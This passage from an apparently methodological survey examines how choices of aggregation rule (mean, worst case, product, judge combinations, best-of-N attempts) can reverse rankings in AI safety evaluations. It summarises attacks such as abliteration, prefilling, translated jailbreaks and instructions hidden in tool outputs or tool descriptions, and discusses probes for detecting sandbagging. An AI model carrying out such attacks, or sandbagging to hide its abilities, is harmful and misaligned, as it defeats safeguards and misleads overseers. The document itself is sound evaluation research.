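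The usual protection is to choose the rule on validation data, then fix both the rule and its threshold before using the test data. Alfano and colleagues compared 648 probe configurations this way. They set the threshold on the same validation data, which could have pushed the false alarm rate on the test data well above the 5% target, but it was 5.4%.

Gao chose the pooling method before the test of injected instructions, making last-token pooling the main analysis. Mean pooling then achieved an AUROC of 0.92 over single attempts, and a researcher choosing a method afterward might have reported that figure. At the threshold set for a 5% false alarm rate, however, mean pooling caught none of the 38 cases that contained a harmful attempt.

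In another experiment, Gao tried to predict when a model would refuse a request. Training a probe to do well at low false alarm rates raised recall from 77.8% to 81.1% at a target false alarm rate of 10%, but lowered AUROC. Gao had already seen the test results, so labelled this finding exploratory. A separate version for a 5% target, fixed in advance, lowered recall from 71.9% to 57.4%.

When data is too scarce to split, researchers can instead correct for the number of candidates. Snell and colleagues divide the permitted chance of error by that number. For 20 candidates, this replaces the 3 in the rule of three with about 6. An operator who wants to choose freely among ten aggregation rules, each with its threshold set at its highest score on harmless texts, needs 528 harmless texts instead of 299 for a 1% target.

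## Published cases in which the rule changed the conclusion

Choosing an aggregation rule after seeing the results can benefit a researcher only if the choice changes the outcome. In a true reversal, changing only the rule, with the same test data and component scores, flips a ranking or the sign of a difference. For example, two Gemini probes swapped ranks when a plain average of nine error rates replaced the weighted one. Many other published reversals do not qualify because the researchers also changed the attacks, the judge or the probe.

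### Average harm and worst harm

*Abliteration* is an attack on models whose weights are public. The attacker estimates the direction in the activations that separates harmful from harmless prompts, then edits the weights so that the model can no longer produce activations along that direction, which removes most refusals. *INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares its own defence, also called INSEP, with six others on eight models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. It uses five attacks, four of which edit the weights. The fifth, *prefilling*, forces the model to continue from a compliant opening.

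They scored each defence as

$$(1-H)\times\min(\text{coherence},\ \text{directness},\ 1-\text{over-refusal})\times\min\left(1,\frac{\text{MMLU}}{\text{MMLU}_{\text{base}}}\right),$$

where $H$ is harm under attack, directness is the share of replies that answer the question, and MMLU is a test of general knowledge. They calculated the score with $H$ as the mean over the five attacks and again with $H$ as the maximum. The harm measurements and the other two factors stayed the same, so this comparison fully meets the test. For four defences of Qwen2.5-7B, the results were:

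| Defence | Mean harm | Worst harm | Score with mean harm | Score with worst harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.075 | 0.171 | 0.865 | 0.776 |
| ART | 0.351 | 0.598 | 0.607 | 0.376 |
| LAT | 0.355 | 0.862 | 0.533 | 0.114 |
| AMRA | 0.063 | 0.117 | 0.419 | 0.395 |

LAT almost completely blocks prefilling, with a harm of 0.002, but fails against an automated search over abliteration settings. When only the worst attack counts, ART's score drops sharply and it falls below AMRA in the ranking. AMRA keeps harm low under every attack, but it scores poorly under both rules because it damages the model so much that only 53% of replies answer the question.

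Over all eight models, INSEP lost 7% of its score under the worst-attack rule and LAT lost 58%. INSEP had been first on every model and stayed first on seven, but the order below it changed much more. AMRA rose from last to third, and 10 of the 28 pairs changed order, counting the undefended model as an eighth option.

The exception was Mistral-7B, where a defence called Representation Rerouting moved ahead of INSEP, 0.581 to 0.559. With this defence, about 38% of the model's replies were incoherent, and incoherent replies get low harm scores. No attack broke the defence under the maximum, partly because the defence had already damaged the model's ability to reply coherently.

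A worst-attack score also depends on which attacks the researchers include. Brugere and colleagues let the attacker on Llama-3.2-1B estimate the direction at any of the last five tokens of the prompt. A version of INSEP trained on the final token alone and one trained on all five had nearly equal composite scores (0.667 and 0.671), but worst-case harm was much higher for the first (0.328) than for the second (0.133).

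### Products, minimums and unequal scales

Replacing a mean with a product can reverse a ranking. Components of 1, 1, 1 and 0.1 have a higher mean than four components of 0.7 (0.78 versus 0.7) but a lower product (0.1 versus 0.24). *E2A-Bench* (2026), which tests how reliably models draw conclusions from financial charts, reports such a reversal, though not in a safety metric. Using the same responses, it ranked the small model Gemma-4-E2B-It 19th of 20 by the product of four components and 6th by their mean.

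Gilda and Gilda (2026), in *Position*, ranked 54 models on ten tasks from HELM, a public leaderboard, first by each model's mean score and then by its lowest. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.89, but no model was in the top five of both. Gilda and Gilda argue that averaging hides weaknesses and that the minimum is the right default when safety is at stake.

Gilda and Gilda's example meets the formal test but is weak evidence for that argument. One of the ten tasks is translation, which HELM grades with BLEU, a measure of word overlap with a reference translation. Good translations can differ in wording, so even strong models get low BLEU scores. They give 0.26 as a typical weakest score, while top models score 0.97 on one of the question-answering tasks. The minimum therefore ranks many models almost entirely by translation, just as the raw maximum over layers followed the layer with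 the largest scale. Standardising each task's scores before taking the minimum would show how much of the reversal remains.

### Two judges, four ways to combine them

*KSAFE-MM* (2026) tests 12 models that read both images and text, using harmful requests in Korean. Two language models, GPT-5 nano and Qwen3-235B, judge each response. The main results count a response as unsafe if either judge flags it, and an appendix tries three other rules. The average attack success rates were:

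| Rule | Culture-specific requests | General requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano alone | 21.4% | 33.1% |
| Qwen3-235B alone | 23.3% | 24.0% |
| Either judge | 30.9% | 37.9% |
| Both judges | 13.8% | 19.2% |

In each column, the "either" and "both" rates add up to the same total as the two single-judge rates. This must be true if all four rules were applied to the same verdicts, in which case only the rule changed.

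The paper's own correlations show that the rule changed the order of the models, although the paper concludes that it affects only the size of the rates, "not the safety ordering". On the general requests, Kendall's $\tau$ between the "either" and "both" rankings was 0.52, where $\tau$ is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. If there are no ties, this means that about 16 of the 66 pairs of models changed order. On the culture-specific requests, $\tau$ was 0.85, which means that about five pairs did. Only the most and least vulnerable models kept the same rank under all four rules.

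On the general requests, choosing a rule is probably close to choosing a judge. The "either" ranking almost matches GPT-5 nano's ranking, with a $\tau$ of 0.94. GPT-5 nano also flags 80% of what Qwen3-235B flags, so requiring both verdicts removes few of Qwen's flags but many of GPT-5 nano's.

### One attempt or many

Counting a request as a success if any attempt works, instead of averaging over attempts, can reverse a ranking of attacks. In tests on GPT-4.1-mini, *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) found that one attack trailed another at one attempt per request but had overtaken it by 15. The attacks, the model and the judge stayed the same, so the rule was almost the only thing that changed. For example, one attack might succeed 10% of the time on every request, while another always works on 30% of requests and never on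 the rest. The first attack loses by 10% to 30% at one attempt but wins by 79% to 30% after 15 independent attempts.

Changing the aggregation rule can also change the conclusion without reversing any ranking. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an automated search for attacks and reports both the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios in which at least one did. Attempts rarely succeeded in areas such as cyberattacks and influence operations, but a persistent search could find a successful attack in most scenarios in those areas. The search deliberately explores many unproductive paths, so the share of successful attempts depends on the search strategy as well as on the model.

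### A deception probe that averages different tokens

In a 2026 experiment with deception probes, the result changed sign by a large margin, but the researcher had changed more than the aggregation rule. The researcher trained the probes on 287 role-playing dialogues and tested them on *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately answers badly to hide what it can do. In earlier tests on five models, such probes had ranked deceptive responses below honest ones, with AUROCs between 0.157 and 0.273. One possible reason was that the training dialogues were free-form, while the sandbagging responses were structured answers to multiple-choice questions.

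To test this, the researcher replaced each sandbagging response with a fixed sentence that states only the chosen answer. One probe averaged activations over the whole response, and another averaged them over the last four tokens. An exploratory run on Llama-3.1-8B determined the choice of four tokens. The researcher then fixed the design before running the main test on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with 912 pairs of original and replaced responses:

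| Tokens averaged | Original response | Fixed template | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.221 | 0.428 | +0.207 |
| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 | −0.192 |

The two changes differ by 0.400, with a 95% interval from 0.350 to 0.448. The template appears to help when measured with the first probe and to hurt when measured with the second.

This case only partly meets the test. Both rules take a mean, but over different tokens. The researcher also fitted a new probe for each rule, so the component scores changed too. The result compares two complete procedures and can't show what would happen if one probe's scores were pooled in two ways.

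The two AUROCs differ by 0.356 on the original responses but by only 0.043 on the template. The gap may be smaller on the template because the last four tokens make up a large part of such a short sentence. Both probes score below chance on the template, so neither would be a useful detector there.

The researcher notes that the experiment doesn't establish that format alone caused the original inversion, because the template also removed the reasoning that had determined each response's label. It also doesn't show that the probes detect deceptive intent, or that the effect occurs in other model families. In an exploratory run on Gemma-2-9B, the template barely changed the AUROC of the whole-response probe. The interval treats the two trained probes as fixed, so it leaves out variation from retraining them.

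Another weakness is that the labels closely track which of two question sets an example came from. That information alone gives an AUROC of 0.946, and the probes may have used it. The pattern in the results also appeared within each set, but one set contained only 21 deceptive examples and the other only 29 honest ones. After the researcher corrected an error in how the code had split some training dialogues, the difference between the two changes was still 0.395.

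Token selection explained less than 1% of the variation among Natarajan and colleagues' deception probes. The two results are compatible, since token selection can have little effect on average but a large effect when a probe is applied to data in a new format.

### The same attack in two places

Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, gave 13 models tasks that required software tools. They hid an attacker's instruction, with identical wording, in either a tool's output or the description of what the tool does. Of the 78 pairs of models, 35 changed order between the two places.

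This effect is large, but it comes from changing the test, since each ranking uses results from only one place and no rule combines the two. Sakib and colleagues also compared the tool-output ranking with a ranking by each model's higher attack success rate across the two places, and 15 pairs of models changed order. That comparison changes both the test and the rule, because it adds the tool-description results and takes a maximum. Eleven of the 15 pairs involve Gemini-3-Flash, which had the second-lowest attack success rate through tool outputs and the highest through descriptions.

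To isolate the rule, both rankings have to use both places. The published results for each model and type of task make this possible. Ranking the models by the average of the two places and then by the worse one changes the order of 14 of the 78 pairs, or 18%. Four models illustrate this:

| Model | Tool output | Tool description | Average | Worse place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 8.8% | 74.6% | 41.7% | 74.6% |
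| Mistral-Large | 61.6% | 53.6% | 57.6% | 61.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.9% | 6.8% | 30.8% | 54.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 42.3% | 30.5% | 36.4% | 42.3% |

Gemini-3-Flash looks safer than Mistral-Large by the mean of two component scores, but less safe by the maximum. GPT-4.1 and GPT-OSS-20B also switch order. The maximum of two scores exceeds their mean by half the difference between the scores, which is 32.9 points for Gemini-3-Flash and 4.0 for Mistral-Large. The order changes because these excesses differ by 28.9 points, while the means differ by only 15.9.

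Some of the 14 reversals are less convincing than others. In two of them, the models' rates in their worse place differ by no more than about 0.1 points. Some rates come from only 25 attempts, which gives a standard error of 10 points for a rate near 50%. The higher of two such noisy rates tends to overstate a model's true worst case.

In the same data, a defence that repeats the user's instruction lowered attack success through tool outputs from 18.1% to 10.4% but raised it through descriptions from 51.1% to 54.6%. The defence helps slightly by the average of the two rates, which fell from 34.6% to 32.5%, but does slight harm by the maximum, though differences this small could be due to chance.

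### When the judge changes

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three small open models, with 50 harmful requests each, and judged the responses in three ways. The first, keyword matching, counts a response as a success if it contains no standard refusal phrase. The second uses a fine-tuned classifier to estimate risk. The third uses a language model, Qwen3-30B, to judge whether the response refuses and how specific and convincing it is.

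The ranking of attacks depended heavily on the judge. Translating requests into languages such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic succeeded in 96.0% of cases according to keyword matching, 62.7% according to the classifier and 2.7% according to Qwen3-30B. It ranked first of the eight attacks under the first two judges and last under the third. In 31 of 50 responses, Vicuna only translated the request back into English, so the response contained neither a refusal nor any help.

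Most of this reversal comes from changes in the component scores rather than in the rule. The judging procedures also aggregated differently when an attack produced several responses. Keyword matching needed only one response to pass, Qwen3-30B judging used the highest score, and a separate model selected one response for the classifier to judge. The experiment can't separate the effect of these aggregation differences from the judges' disagreement about individual responses.

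When success rates were averaged over the attacks, Vicuna was the most vulnerable of the three target models under every judge, followed by Qwen3-8B and then Llama 2. Using each model's strongest attack instead of the average changed this order only slightly. Vicuna and Qwen3-8B tied at 100% under keyword matching, and Llama 2 was more vulnerable than Qwen3-8B under the classifier, by 60% to 58%, a difference of one request.

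In a follow-up on Vicuna, Nguyen and colleagues changed the number of attempts. The success rate of an attack based on nested fictional stories rose from 32% to 66% when they allowed it five responses instead of one. The success rate of an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request fell from 64% to 16% when they cut it from five parallel searches to one. The ranking of the two attacks reversed, but the second change also altered which prompts the attack explored, so this case also involves more than a change of aggregation rule.

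Other studies that changed the judge found smaller effects. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) applied 12 versions of a judge's instructions to fixed responses from six models. The average $\tau$ between the resulting rankings was 0.89, and the reversals were mainly among the middle-ranked models. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) varied both the tests and the scoring for 13 models. Models near the top and bottom were fairly stable, while one in the middle moved across nine positions. Middle-ranked models often have similar scores, so a small change can reorder them. A system can also move from one end of a ranking towards the other when its components or its rivals' components differ greatly, as happened with Gemini-3-Flash and AMRA.

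### Rules that agreed, and selective publication

*Red Teaming Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares models trained to reason at length with the ordinary models they came from. It summarises truthfulness, safety and efficiency in eight ways each: the mean, the worst one, three or five tasks, three quantiles, and a set of important tasks that experts chose without seeing the results. The reasoning models did worse in all 24 comparisons, but the safety gap ranged from 2.1 points at the median to 11.3 points on the worst task.

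The eight summaries don't confirm the result independently, because they reuse the same task scores and the worst task is also among the worst three and the worst five. Their agreement on the overall sign can also hide reversals for individual models. On the five safety tasks in one of the paper's tables, a reasoning model built from Llama-3.1-8B is safer than the original by the mean but less safe by the maximum. Attacks succeeded 54.9% of the time on average against the reasoning model and 57.9% against the original, but the rates on each model's worst task were 94.3% and 61.8%, respectively. The reasoning model's worst task was copyright violation, which some operators would consider less serious than self-harm, the original's worst task.

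Checks outside AI safety have also found stable winners. *Manekko* (2026) introduces a model for medical images and ranks it against competitors by five rules in four settings. The model came first every time. *OpenMHC* (2026), a benchmark for data from wearable devices, varied its reference models and metrics, and the top three models stayed the same.

These cases can't show how often the choice of rule matters, because publication is selective in both directions. Developers have a reason to report a check that leaves their own system in first place, as it did for INSEP and Manekko, while researchers who argue that a metric is unreliable have a reason to report examples in which it fails. Suppose 100 teams try a second rule and it changes the conclusion for 20 of them. If all 20 publish the comparison but only a quarter of the other 80 do, half of the published comparisons will show a reversal.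 If the 20 leave it out and the other 80 all publish theirs, no published comparison will show a reversal.

Published component scores reduce this problem, because readers can apply other rules themselves. They still have to count reversals across all pairs, since a large table will usually contain a striking one. The attack-placement study's 14 of 78 pairs is a complete count for one set of models, whereas the comparison of Llama-3.1-8B with its reasoning version is a single selected example.
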